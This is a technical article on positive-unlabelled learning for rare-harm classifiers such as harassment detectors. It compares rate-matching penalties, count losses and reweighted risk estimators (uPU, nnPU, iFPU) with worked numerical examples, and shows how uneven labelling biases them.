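All four penalties discourage a model from calling everything harassment. But in the direction Topaz uses, the KL penalty is very small when the model finds no harassment among the unlabelled examples. Reversing the divergence makes that penalty infinite. All four penalties are small when the predicted rate is double or half the correct one, so their weight needs to be chosen carefully.

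### What the average can and cannot teach

To see how an average penalty changes individual predictions, let z be the number a network produces for a message before converting it to a probability f. If the penalty D depends only on the average prediction p̂ over n messages, its gradient for message i is

∂D/∂zᵢ = D′(p̂) × fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) / n.

The slope D′(p̂) is the same for every message, so the penalty pushes every score down if the predicted rate is too high and up if it is too low. The size of the push depends on f(1 − f), which is 0.25 for a message with a predicted probability of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. The scores of uncertain messages therefore change most, but the penalty contains no information about which of those messages are harassing.

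That information comes from the labelled positives. Suppose a model can distinguish only the platform's three kinds of message, and reviewers labelled 52% of the positives in each, as before. The blanks then contain 120 threats, 870 messages with the coded phrase and 8,750 others. The loss on the labels pushes up the scores of the first two kinds, while the penalty pushes down the scores of all three. If the average score over the blanks must equal exactly 2.46%, the total loss is lowest when threats score 1, coded messages score 0.138 and the others score 0. These are the correct probabilities, since 120 of the 870 unlabelled coded messages are harassing.

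If the penalty has too little weight, the predicted positive rate stays above the target. With Topaz's KL penalty and λ = 10, the coded messages score 0.57 and the predicted rate is 6.3%, more than twice the target. Raising λ to 100 lowers the rate to 3.2%, and λ = 1,000 lowers it to 2.6%. The labels push scores up, and the KL penalty is too flat near the target to offset this unless its weight is large. A penalty on the absolute difference does not flatten out, so it holds the rate exactly at the target once λ exceeds 1/β, about 41 here. Bepler and colleagues compared their penalties at proportions of 1.5% and 3.5%, but they evaluated the models on how well they ranked items, which can be good even when the predicted rate is too high.

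Effland and Collins also had to raise the penalty's weight, λ_u, from 1 to 10, because at 1 the loss on the labels outweighed the penalty. The right value depends on how each part of the loss is scaled, so neither 10 nor 41 will suit every training script. In Dist-PU, the factor 2π makes the labelled term smaller for rarer classes, which keeps the two terms roughly in proportion.

The upward pull of the labels also explains why overestimating the proportion does more harm than underestimating it. On English news text where 23% of words belonged to names, Effland and Collins tried several targets with no margin. A target of 15% gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88.1, the true 23% gave 87.1, and 30% gave 79.4. With a margin, the upper end of the range mattered most. A range of 0% to 30% gave 83.9, while 0% to 10% gave 88.0. In their main experiments, they allowed a range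 of 10% to 20% for every data set, but the trained models did not all predict 20%. The models' predicted shares differed from the true ones by 1.8 percentage points on average.

### Penalties on the count in each batch

A second group of methods uses the distribution of the number of positives in a batch, as well as the average. If a developer draws 40 unlabelled examples at random from a large pool where 2.5% are positive, the expected number of positives is one. Under the binomial distribution, the draw will contain none 36% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. A model's predictions also imply a distribution over the number of positives in a batch, and the penalty can be based on the difference between the two distributions.

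Calculating the model's distribution over the number of positives directly would mean listing every possible combination of labels, and a batch of 64 has about 18 billion billion of them. Shukla and colleagues avoid this by adding one item at a time. The total after each new item equals a given count if the earlier items already had that many positives and the new item is negative, or if they had one fewer and the new item is positive. Suppose the model gives three messages probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of being positive.

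| Messages included | No positives | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | – | – |
| First (0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| First two (0.2 added) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | – |
| All three (0.3 added) | 0.504 | 0.398 | 0.092 | 0.006 |

For example, there are two ways to get exactly one positive among three messages. Either the first two contain no positives and the third is positive (0.72 × 0.3 = 0.216), or the first two contain one positive and the third is negative (0.26 × 0.7 = 0.182). The total probability is 0.398. For k messages, the number of steps in the full calculation is proportional to k², and every step is differentiable. The program should store logarithms of the probabilities, because products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to represent.

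Shukla and colleagues' count loss is

KL(Bin(k, β) ‖ predicted count),

to which they add ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled positives. In the three-message example the average prediction is 0.2. A binomial distribution with that rate gives probabilities of 0.512, 0.384, 0.096 and 0.008 for zero to three positives, and the divergence is only about 0.0007. An average penalty would be exactly zero. Predictions of 0.6, 0 and 0 also average 0.2, but they rule out two or three positives, so the count loss becomes infinite.

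Shukla and colleagues also propose a cheaper variant that uses only the expected count:

−log p(predicted count = kβ).

The developer has to choose a batch size for which kβ is a whole number, or round kβ. The same algorithm can calculate the probability that the count falls within a range, which would suit a platform that knows its proportion only approximately.

Topaz has a count penalty too, called GE-binomial. If q(j) is the model's probability of j positives in a batch of N and p(j) is the binomial probability, the penalty is the cross-entropy

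−Σ q(j) log p(j), for j from 0 to N.

The preprint omits the minus sign from this formula and starts the sum at 1 instead of 0. A developer should restore the sign and the zero term, because the formula as printed would train the model to produce unlikely counts. Bepler and colleagues replace the exact q with a normal curve whose mean is the sum of the predictions and whose variance is the sum of g(1 − g), where g is the predicted probability. This is faster, but the curve fits badly when the expected number of positives in the batch is below one.

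GE-binomial was introduced because the KL penalty gives biased gradients when it is calculated batch by batch. In tests on two data sets, the two methods performed similarly overall. GE-binomial was significantly better with 10 labelled particles on the easier data set and with 1,000 on the harder one, while the KL penalty was better with 50 to 250 on the harder data set.

### The constant prediction

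A model that gives every unlabelled message the same probability, β, has exactly the right average prediction. Any penalty on the average is therefore zero, even though the predictions don't distinguish harassing messages from the rest. Zhao and colleagues point out this solution for Dist-PU and call it trivial.

Matching the whole distribution of counts does not remove the problem. If every prediction equals β, the number of predicted positives follows the binomial distribution exactly, so KL(Binomial ‖ predicted count) is also zero, as is the KL divergence in the other direction.

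A batch of two messages shows how strongly the losses favour the constant prediction. Half the messages in the pool are positive, so half of all batches contain one positive and the rest contain none or two. One model predicts 0.5 for every message. The other, much more useful model predicts 0.9 for every positive and 0.1 for every negative.

| Penalty | Constant model, every batch | Useful model, one positive | Useful model, none or two | Useful model, average |
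|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Binomial ‖ predicted count) | 0 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| KL(predicted count ‖ Binomial) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| −log p(predicted count = 1) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1.71 | 0.96 |
| GE-binomial cross-entropy | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.26 | 1.04 |

On average, both KL divergences and the expected-count variant penalise the useful model more than the constant one. The expected-count variant rewards confident, correct predictions in a batch with exactly one positive, but penalises them heavily in the other batches. It works better in learning from label proportions, where the developer knows the true number of positives in each group and doesn't have to assume that every group has the average number.

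GE-binomial is the exception. Its cross-entropy equals KL(predicted count ‖ Binomial) plus the entropy of the predicted count (a measure of how uncertain the count is). The constant model's count is more uncertain, and the added entropy exactly cancels its advantage in KL. More generally, when averaged over random batches from a large pool, GE-binomial depends only on the model's average prediction, so two models with the same average get the same penalty. In effect, it is a penalty on the average prediction with unbiased batch gradients.

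The model therefore has to learn which messages are positive mainly from the loss on labelled positives. If it gives each of the platform's 260 labelled messages a probability of 2.46%, the loss is −log 0.0246 = 3.7 per message. Raising the scores of threats and coded phrases reduces this loss, and the penalty then pushes down the scores of other messages to keep the predicted positive rate at its target.

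This defence depends on the model treating similar messages alike. A large network could memorise the 260 labelled messages, giving each a probability of 100%, and still give every unlabelled message 2.46%. Both parts of the loss would then be close to zero, even though the network could not recognise a new threat. The usual protections against memorisation therefore matter. Bepler and colleagues added a second network that has to reconstruct each image from the classifier's internal features, which stops the classifier from keeping only what it needs to identify the labelled examples. This second network helped when there were few labels, but they recommend leaving it out when there are more than 250.

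Dist-PU adds an entropy term, averaged over the unlabelled items, where s is the model's score:

−[s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s)].

The entropy term is largest at s = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so minimising it pushes scores above 0.5 towards 1 and scores below 0.5 towards 0. If all the scores are 2.46%, the entropy term pushes them towards zero while the rate penalty pushes them back up, and the two together provide no information about which messages should score higher. The entropy term becomes useful once the labels have made some scores higher than others. It also has less effect on rare classes, since its value for the constant prediction is 0.69 when half the items are positive but only 0.12 on the platform's blanks.

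Pushing scores to 0 or 1 also assumes that the classes are separable. An unlabelled message with the coded phrase has a 13.8% chance of being harassing, so a model that uses only the phrase should give it a score of 0.138. A strong entropy term would drive that score towards zero.

The entropy term also risks reinforcing early mistakes, because it makes the model more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Zhao and colleagues counter this with Mixup, which blends two training images and trains the model to make a correspondingly blended prediction. Their full loss adds the Mixup term and a second entropy term for the blended images. They measured what each part contributed on a standard set of small photographs, with vehicles as the positive class.

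| Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline using sampled blanks as negatives | 84.9% |
| Rate matching only | 89.3% |
| Rate matching and entropy | 89.4% |
| Rate matching and Mixup | 91.6% |
| All three | 91.9% |

In this experiment, the model trained with rate matching alone did not end up predicting the same value for every example, and adding an entropy term helped little. The experiment had 1,000 labelled positives and a class proportion of 40%, so it is weak evidence about rare harms. Zhao and colleagues searched for an entropy weight between 0 and 0.1, and found that performance fell sharply above 0.5. A developer could reasonably start without the entropy term.

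### Batch size

Networks usually train on small batches, and a small batch seldom has the same proportion of positives as the full data. If 0.5% of messages are positive, 73% of random batches of 64 messages contain no positives (0.995⁶⁴ = 0.73). Any batch with a positive has a positive rate of at least 1.6%, three times the target.

| Batch size | Expected positives | Batches with none | Typical error in the batch's true rate |
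|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.3 | 73% | 176% of the target |
| 256 | 1.3 | 28% | 88% |
| 1,024 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 4,096 | 20.5 | almost none | 22% |

These errors don't simply average out over training. For a squared penalty calculated batch by batch, the average cost is

(overall predicted rate − target)² + (variance of the predictions) / n,

where n is the batch size. The second term rises as a model separates positives from negatives more clearly, so it favours the constant prediction. At 0.5% and a batch size of 64, a perfect classifier has an average cost of 0.000078, while a model that finds no positives costs 0.000025. The perfect classifier becomes the cheaper of the two only when a batch contains more than about one positive on average, which at this proportion means about 200 messages.

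Count penalties have a similar problem. Under GE-binomial, a model that predicts no positives gets a penalty of 0.32 per batch of 64, lower than the average of 0.72 for a perfect classifier. The expected-count variant uses the expected number of positives in the batch, kβ, which is 0.32 and rounds to zero. The loss then becomes −log p(no positives), or the sum of −log(1 − f) over the batch. This is ordinary cross-entropy with every unlabelled example treated as a negative, which is the default the penalty was meant to replace.

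Batch sizes from the published experiments are a poor guide for rare harms. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 128 and 256, but 40% to 50% of their items were positive. Cole and colleagues used only 8 or 16 images, but each image contributed predictions for 20 to 312 categories. Effland and Collins used as few as two documents, but each could contain hundreds of words.

If memory allows, the simplest remedy is a larger batch of blanks for the penalty. This batch can be separate from the labelled one. Otherwise, the developer can keep a running average of the predicted rate, as PULDA does in its own form:

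r ← (1 − a) r + a × (average prediction in the current batch).

With a = 0.01 and batches of 64, r reflects about 12,700 messages. At 0.5%, these would include about 64 positives, which reduces the typical error to about 12%. The program then calculates the slope of the penalty at r and applies it to the current batch's predictions. If it differentiates through the running average instead, the gradient is multiplied by a, and λ has to be 100 times larger to compensate. A smaller a reduces the noise further but makes r slower to respond, because more of it comes from predictions the model made before its latest updates.

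A margin like Effland and Collins's γ is better suited to uncertainty about π itself. The stratified audit described earlier gave an interval of 0.37% to 0.77%, which corresponds to a target of 0.57% and a margin of 0.20 percentage points. For a rare class, the margin must be smaller than the target. With Effland and Collins's margin of 5 points, the permitted range on this platform would be 0% to 5.57%, so a model that classified nothing as harmful would receive no penalty. A margin wide enough to cover the noise in batches of 64 would have the same problem, so a platform with small batches needs the running average as well.

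## Using the proportion to reweight the training loss

The main alternative to a rate penalty uses π as a weight in the loss instead of setting a target for the predicted positive rate. It estimates what the training loss would be if every message had a correct label, and it needs π to do this without labelled negatives.

### The unbiased risk

With full labels, a developer would minimise

risk = π P⁺ + (1 − π) N⁻,

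where P⁺ is the average loss on positives when the right answer is "positive", and N⁻ is the average loss on negatives when the right answer is "negative". PU data contain no labelled negatives, so the developer can't calculate N⁻ directly.

The unlabelled pool makes up for this, because it is a mixture of positives and negatives. Suppose the developer treats the whole pool as negative and gets an average loss of U⁻. If P⁻ is the average loss on positives treated as negatives, then, as *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016) sets out,

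U⁻ = π P⁻ + (1 − π) N⁻.

Rearranging this gives (1 − π) N⁻ = U⁻ − π P⁻, and therefore

risk = π P⁺ + U⁻ − π P⁻.

The developer can estimate P⁺ and P⁻ from the labelled positives and U⁻ from the pool. Under SCAR the resulting risk estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true risk. Du Plessis and colleagues proposed the first estimator of this kind in 2014, and researchers call the method unbiased PU learning, or uPU.

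The pool must contain positives at the full rate π. A platform with one partly labelled sample should therefore calculate U⁻ over all 10,000 messages, including the 260 labelled ones. Each labelled message then counts as 500/260 = 1.92 positives and −1.92 negatives, and every message in the pool counts once as a negative. With cross-entropy and a model that can distinguish only the three kinds of message, the weights add up as follows.

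| Kind of message | Positive weight | Negative weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | 250 | 250 − 250 = 0 | 1 |
| Coded phrase | 250 | 1,000 − 250 = 750 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 8,750 | 0 |

These are the correct probabilities, and they average 5%. There is no penalty weight λ to tune, but the predicted rate still depends on the π that the developer supplies. If π is set to 2.5%, the best scores fall to 0.5, 0.125 and 0, which average 2.5%.

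If the loss counts errors, the unbiased risk becomes the error-rate formula that Dist-PU starts from. Dist-PU then keeps the share of examples flagged close to π, whereas uPU sets no lower limit on it.

Unlabelled data can sometimes be worth more than labelled negatives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a result that uPU has a tighter error bound than ordinary supervised learning when

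π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − π)/√n₋,

where n₊, n_u and n₋ are the numbers of labelled positives, unlabelled items and labelled negatives. With 260 labelled positives and a fresh pool of 10,000 messages, uPU has the better bound unless the supervised method has more than about 5,300 labelled negatives. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better classifier, and the result applies only to fairly simple models.

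### Why the negative part can fall below zero

The quantity U⁻ − π P⁻ estimates the loss on negatives, and this estimate can fall below zero even though the true loss cannot. Suppose π is 0.05 and the labelled positives have an average loss of 3.0 when treated as negatives, which corresponds to a score of about 95%. The amount to subtract is 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15. If the pool's average loss is 0.20, the estimate is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. If it is 0.10, the estimate is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05.

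The second case usually means that the network has memorised the labelled messages. If it scored the unlabelled positives about as high as the labelled ones, they alone would add about 0.15 to the pool's average loss. An average of 0.10 means that it scores them lower, even though under SCAR both groups contain the same kinds of message.

Training makes this worse, because the optimiser can keep reducing the total by raising the scores of the labelled messages. With cross-entropy, the total has no lower limit because the loss itself has no upper limit. With the sigmoid loss, which is one minus the probability given to the right answer, the total can still be negative, but it can't fall below −π.

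An overestimate of π can have the same effect without memorisation. If the developer enters 10% for the example platform, the negative weight for threats becomes 250 − 500 = −250, and the loss keeps falling as their score approaches 1.

Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, with even digits as the positive class, 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. uPU worked as intended with a linear model, but with a neural network the training loss fell below zero. The network's loss on test images stopped improving and ended higher than that of a supervised network trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives.

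### The non-negative correction

Their remedy, non-negative PU learning (nnPU), stops the negative part at zero:

risk = π P⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − π P⁻).

The program checks U⁻ − π P⁻ on each batch. If the value is zero or more, it takes an ordinary training step on the whole loss. If the value is negative, it takes a step that raises the value, which undoes some of the overfitting. A developer can set the program to allow small negative values or to take smaller reverse steps, but the main experiments used neither option.

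The correction makes the estimate slightly too high on average, because it replaces some negative values with zero and never lowers any value. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow, provided the true loss on negatives stays above some positive amount. On the digits, nnPU had a lower final test loss than either uPU or the supervised network.

Later experiments also show large gains. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) reports F1 scores of 2.4 for plain cross-entropy, 26.8 for uPU and 83.7 for nnPU. Cross-entropy still had an accuracy of 60% while finding almost none of the positives.

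When harmful messages are rare, small batches can trigger reverse steps by chance. Suppose 0.5% of messages are positive, the labelled positives have an average loss of 3.0 when treated as negatives, and the true negatives have an average loss of 0.01. A batch of 64 contains no positives 73% of the time, and the value is then 0.010 − (0.005 × 3.0) = −0.005. The program would therefore take a reverse step on most batches even if the network had memorised nothing. This would rarely happen with batches of 4,096. Allowing negative values down to −0.015 would also prevent it, but would almost completely disable the correction in this example.

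Kiryo and colleagues also tested nnPU with proportions between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one. Underestimates generally did more harm than overestimates, and on CIFAR-10 the value that was 20% too high gave the best result. Effland and Collins found the opposite with their rate penalty. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a larger π triggers the correction more often, moving training further from uPU, which overfitted badly on all their data sets. The true proportions in their experiments were between 40% and 50%, so the result may not hold for rare harms.

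*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the cut-off at zero with another term to stabilise the estimate, and describes that term as robust to moderate errors in π.

### Balancing errors and limiting costs

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that nnPU tends to push the estimated loss on negatives all the way down to its cut-off at zero. Training then gives too much weight to the negative class, and the model's error rates on the two classes become unequal. Their method, DC-PU, uses the loss on positives as the lower limit instead of zero and adds a constraint that the two losses should be equal. They report higher accuracy and steadier training than with other estimators of this type.

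Equal error rates are a questionable goal for a rare class. On the example platform, an error rate of 10% for both classes means 50 missed messages and 950 false alarms. If only 0.5% of messages were harassing, the same rate would mean 5 missed messages and 995 false alarms. A developer could instead aim for equal numbers of misses and false alarms. The classifier would then flag as many messages as there are positives, which is the condition a proportion constraint imposes.

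Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ALM-PU*, also turn PU learning into a constrained problem, but they constrain a cost. They minimise the loss on a set of reliably labelled items while limiting the cost over the unlabelled set. One of their aims is to avoid needing π. They report an average improvement of 2% in key metrics over earlier methods.

Limiting the loss on unlabelled messages does not fix the predicted rate. Suppose the loss is the average of −log(1 − f) over those messages, where f is the predicted probability. A model that gives every message a score of 4.9% has a loss of about 0.05. A model that gives 1% of messages a score of 99.3% and the rest zero has about the same loss, but its predicted rate is only about 1%. A developer who knows π and wants the predicted rate to match it would need a separate rate constraint.

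### How the two approaches compare

Shukla and colleagues compared their count loss with uPU, nnPU and conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR). CVIR is the training half of Garg and colleagues' alternating method, and it uses the proportion to decide how many unlabelled items to set aside. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Count loss | Expected-count variant | CVIR | nnPU | uPU |
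|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| Digit 1 against 7 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Binarised CIFAR | 80.1 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 77.2 | 76.7 |
| Cats against dogs | 74.8 | 76.5 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 68.8 |

Binarised CIFAR splits the ten classes of photographs into two groups of five. CVIR did best on that task, and the expected-count variant did best at telling cats from dogs. The differences on digits are too small to matter much. Count loss beat nnPU on every task, by 0.3 to 3.0 points.

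The comparison is biased towards the count objectives, because Shukla and colleagues reported their own methods' results from the single epoch that did best on validation data, but averaged the other methods' results over ten epochs. This could account for part of the 3.2-point lead over CVIR on cats against dogs, where the expected-count variant's results also had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three runs. CVIR's win on binarised CIFAR is more convincing because it came despite this bias.

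Rankings also change from one study to another. In the *Noisy-Pair* results, nnPU had a higher F1 score than Garg and colleagues' full method, with 83.7 against 80.7 on CIFAR-10 and 79.3 against 49.9 on STL-10, another set of photographs. The full method has to estimate the proportion as well as train the classifier, so this comparison is not a direct test of CVIR.

Shukla and colleagues set the remaining proportion, β, to 0.5 in every task, so almost any batch of reasonable size contains many positives. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about a harm that occurs in one message in 200.

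### Which form suits a rare class

Reweighted losses have their own weakness when positives are rare. The term for labelled positives is multiplied by π, so when π is 0.5% it contributes little and the unlabelled pool dominates the loss. If the loss counts errors, a model that flags nothing has a risk of only 0.005.

Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, address this with *focal loss*, which reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. For a positive with score p, the loss is

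−(1 − p)^γ log p,

and the version for negatives swaps p and 1 − p. They use γ = 3 and put this loss into the nnPU formula, calling the result iFPU.

Focal loss greatly reduces the contribution of easy negatives. Suppose a model gives 9,500 harmless messages a score of 0.05 each. Under cross-entropy, their combined loss equals that of about 210 harassing messages with a score of 0.1. Under focal loss with γ = 3, their combined loss is smaller than that of one such harassing message.

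Zavitsanos and Paliouras tested the methods on 14 small tabular data sets in which 1% to 14% of items were positive. They hid some of the positive labels, either at random or more often for positives that resembled negatives. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for tree-based models when only 25% of positives kept their labels. Random guessing would score about 0.06 on average on these data sets.

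| Method | Random labelling | Labels missing more often on hard positives |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks as negatives | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| uPU | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| nnPU | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| iFPU | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| PU Hellinger random forest | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Full labels, standard loss | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The PU Hellinger random forest builds its trees with a splitting rule designed for imbalanced classes, and it relies on SCAR. It performed as well as iFPU under random labelling, but its performance dropped more than iFPU's when the labels were biased.

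The type of model mattered more than the loss. With a five-layer neural network instead of trees, uPU, nnPU and iFPU all scored between 0.11 and 0.14. A version of nnPU that weights positives as if they were more common did no better. The data sets had at most 5,000 rows, and with 25% of positives labelled, the one with the fewest positives would have had about three labelled examples for training. The experiments therefore don't show how these losses would perform with a large pretrained text model.

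Zavitsanos and Paliouras also applied iFPU to misstatements in company accounts, which resemble hidden policy violations. Only 1% of the 47,086 annual reports contained a misstatement, and investigators often found the misstatements years later, so about 40% of the positives in the training data had no label. The researchers measured R-precision, which is the share of true positives among the top R reports, where R is the total number of positives. An existing neural network scored 17.6% when it treated unlabelled reports as negatives and 19.1% with iFPU. A tree-based model with iFPU scored 20.0%.

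The authors also varied π from a quarter to four times its true value. Ranking performance changed little overall, and severe underestimates caused the largest drops. But a model can rank messages well and still predict the wrong number of positives, and focal loss makes this more likely because it distorts the scores. On the example platform, a coded message has a 25% chance of being harassing, but the score that minimises focal loss with γ = 3 is about 0.42. The average prediction over all 10,000 messages would be 6.7% instead of 5%, even with the correct π.

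A platform with several categories can use the method in *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which penalises a model more for mistaking a labelled item for a negative than for confusing two labelled classes. The method assumes that each item belongs to only one class. If a message can break several rules at once, a separate loss for each category, with its own π, fits better.

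Zavitsanos and Paliouras did not test a rate penalty, so their results don't show whether one would do better than reweighting on rare classes. For a review queue, where the order of messages matters most, iFPU is the best supported of the reweighted losses at rates of 1% to 14%. If the platform needs the scores as probabilities, nnPU with cross-entropy is a better starting point. A rate penalty is more suitable if the platform needs to control the number of flags directly and can use batches large enough to contain several positives.

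## Whether the right overall rate corrects the bias of missing labels

Rate penalties and reweighted losses both use the class proportion to set how many positives a model should find, but neither uses information about which kinds of positives reviewers missed. A known proportion fully corrects the bias if every positive had the same chance of being labelled, or if the classes are separable and every kind of positive has some labels. Otherwise the model can predict the right number of positives but choose many of the wrong examples.

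### One data set and four ways of labelling it

The following example is hypothetical, and its results are original calculations. A platform holds 10,000 messages of three kinds, and at first the model can distinguish them only by kind.

| Group | Messages | Harmful | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: contains a slur | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| B: contains a coded phrase | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| C: contains neither | 8,600 | 0 | 0 |
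| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 |

The developer knows that π is 5% and trains on the labelled positives, on condition that the predictions over all 10,000 messages add up to 500. Write n for the number of messages in a group, ℓ for the number of labelled ones, and f for the probability the model gives to each message in the group. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the labels,

ℓ_A log f_A + ℓ_B log f_B + ℓ_C log f_C,

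subject to

400 f_A + 1,000 f_B + 8,600 f_C = 500.

This is the loss on labelled positives used with rate penalties, combined with a penalty strong enough to hold the total exactly.

At the best solution, the developer cannot raise the log-likelihood by moving predicted positives from one group to another. One extra predicted positive in a group raises f by 1/n, which raises the log-likelihood by ℓ/(nf). This gain must be the same in every group that receives any predicted positives, except in a group where f has reached 1 and can go no higher. If μ is the common gain, then

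f = (ℓ/n) / μ, or 1 if that value exceeds 1.

Each group's prediction is therefore its labelled share divided by the same constant μ, capped at 1. The constant is set so that the predictions add up to 500. If no group reaches the cap, μ is the total number of labels divided by 500, which is the labelling rate c.

The table shows the results of this rule in four cases, each with 260 labels. In Cases 3 and 4, the model can also tell harmful messages from harmless ones within each group, and the figures are for the harmful messages.

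| Case | Labels in A and B | Blanks as negatives | Total held at 500 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Even labelling | 156 and 104 | 0.39 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.20 |
| 2. Uneven labelling | 240 and 20 | 0.60 and 0.02 | 1.00 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.20 |
| 3. Uneven, separable classes | 240 and 20 | 0.80 and 0.10 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 4. Group B never labelled | 260 and 0 | 0.87 and 0 | 1.00 and undetermined | 1.00 and 1.00 |

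In Case 1, reviewers label 52% of the harmful messages in each group, so SCAR holds. The labelled shares are 39% and 10.4%, and dividing each by 0.52 gives the true shares, 75% and 20%. The constraint has the same effect as dividing every score by c.

In Case 2, reviewers label 80% of the harmful messages that contain a slur and 10% of those that contain the coded phrase. This pattern is plausible because, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, labelled examples may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive. The labelled shares are now 60% in group A and 2% in group B. Dividing 0.60 by 0.52 would give 1.15, so predictions for group A are capped at 1, and the group accounts for 400 of the 500 predicted positives. The other 100 go to group B, where each message gets a prediction of 0.10.

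Treating blanks as negatives would have produced only 260 predicted positives, so the constraint adds 240. Group A was short by 60 and receives 160, while group B was short by 180 and receives 80. The total is now right, but group A has 100 too many and group B 100 too few. The constraint has made the prediction for group A worse, because it raises the predicted rate from 0.60 to 1.00 when the true rate is 0.75.

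These errors could change what the platform does. Suppose it removes messages that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.15 and 0.9 to reviewers. With the true probabilities, reviewers would see both the messages that contain slurs and the coded messages. With the constrained model's probabilities, the platform would remove every message that contains a slur, including 100 harmless ones, and nobody would review the coded messages, 200 of which are harmful.

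Reweighting the loss does no better in Case 2. The unbiased risk estimator also pushes group A's score to 1, but it doesn't pass the remainder on to group B, which gets 0.02 / 0.52 = 0.04. The error-rate formula that Zhao and colleagues start from fails too, because it takes the miss rate from the labelled positives. A classifier that flags only group A misses 200 harmful messages and wrongly flags 100 others, an error rate of 3%. Among the labelled positives, however, it misses only 20 of 260, and the formula gives

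2 × 5% × 7.7% + 4% − 5% = −0.2%.

Case 3 keeps the same uneven labels but gives the model more features, such as the earlier conversation, so that it can separate harmful from harmless messages. Of the 300 harmful messages that contain a slur, reviewers have labelled 240. All 300 reach a score of 1 first and account for 300 of the 500 predicted positives. The remaining 200 match the number of harmful coded messages, so those also reach 1 and every harmless message gets zero. In Case 2, harmless messages in group A could account for 100 predicted positives because the model had to give them the same score as the harmful ones. This can't happen in Case 3 because the model can score the two classes differently.

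The correction in Case 3 works only because π is not estimated from the labels. The estimators described earlier would take the labelling rate from the harmful messages with a slur, where it is 80%, and estimate π as 2.6% / 0.8 = 3.25%. That target would leave only 25 predicted positives for the 200 harmful coded messages.

In Case 4, reviewers label 260 of the 300 harmful messages that contain a slur and none of those that contain the coded phrase, perhaps because they don't know what it means. The model still gives the harmful messages with a slur a probability of 1, which leaves 200 predicted positives to assign. It can assign them to the harmful coded messages, assign them to any 200 harmless messages, or spread them evenly over all 9,700 remaining messages. The loss is the same for all three assignments, so it doesn't determine where the missing positives belong.

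The result depends on what the coded messages have in common with the labelled ones. If they are aimed at the same people as the slurs, their scores may rise along with those of the labelled messages. If they share nothing with the labelled messages, training does not push their scores above those of harmless text. Spreading the 200 predicted positives evenly over the remaining messages then gives each a score of about 0.02, so the 200 harmful coded messages account for only about 4 of the predicted positives.

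If the developer knew the labelling propensity in each group, they could easily correct Case 2 by dividing by it: 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 and 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20. The propensity weights in *PUe* (2026) are based on the same idea. This correction is impossible in Case 4 because group B's propensity is zero, so the developer would need new labels or other outside information.

### An experiment with uneven labels

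Bekker and Davis ran a test close to Case 2 in the 2018 paper that introduced the SAR assumption. They took newsgroup posts in four broad categories (computing, recreation, science and talk) and built 12 tasks, each separating one category from another. A positive post's propensity, or chance of being labelled, was the product of three factors, one for each of three words. Each factor was 0.9 if the word was present and 0.5 if it was absent. A positive post with all three words therefore had a 73% chance of a label, and one with none of them had a 12.5% chance.

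The table gives the average F1 score over the 12 tasks.

| What the method uses | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Assumes even labelling and estimates the labelling rate | 0.60 |
| Assumes even labelling but has the true overall rate | 0.65 |
| Has the true propensity of every post | 0.69 |
| Has all the labels | 0.74 |

Using the true overall rate closed about half of the gap between assuming even labelling and knowing every propensity. Bekker and Davis say it helped because a method that assumes SCAR takes the labelling rate from the kind of positive with the most labels, and so overestimates that rate, as in Case 3. The true rate corrects the overestimate but not the assumption that all positives are equally likely to have labels, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

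The experiment did not test a rate penalty. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each blank is to be positive and retraining the classifier on those estimates, and the known rate enters as a constant propensity:

chance that a blank is positive = f(1 − c) / (1 − cf).

This procedure has no term that holds the predicted total at π. In Case 2, it would settle at 1.00 for group A and 0.04 for group B, a total of about 438. Between 40% and 60% of the posts in each task were positive, so the scores are also weak evidence about rare harms. In a further test, Bekker and Davis cut one class to 30% of its size, which lowered π to about 23% when they cut the positive class. On the unbalanced data, PU learning fell further behind training on full labels, and knowing either the true rate or the true propensities helped.

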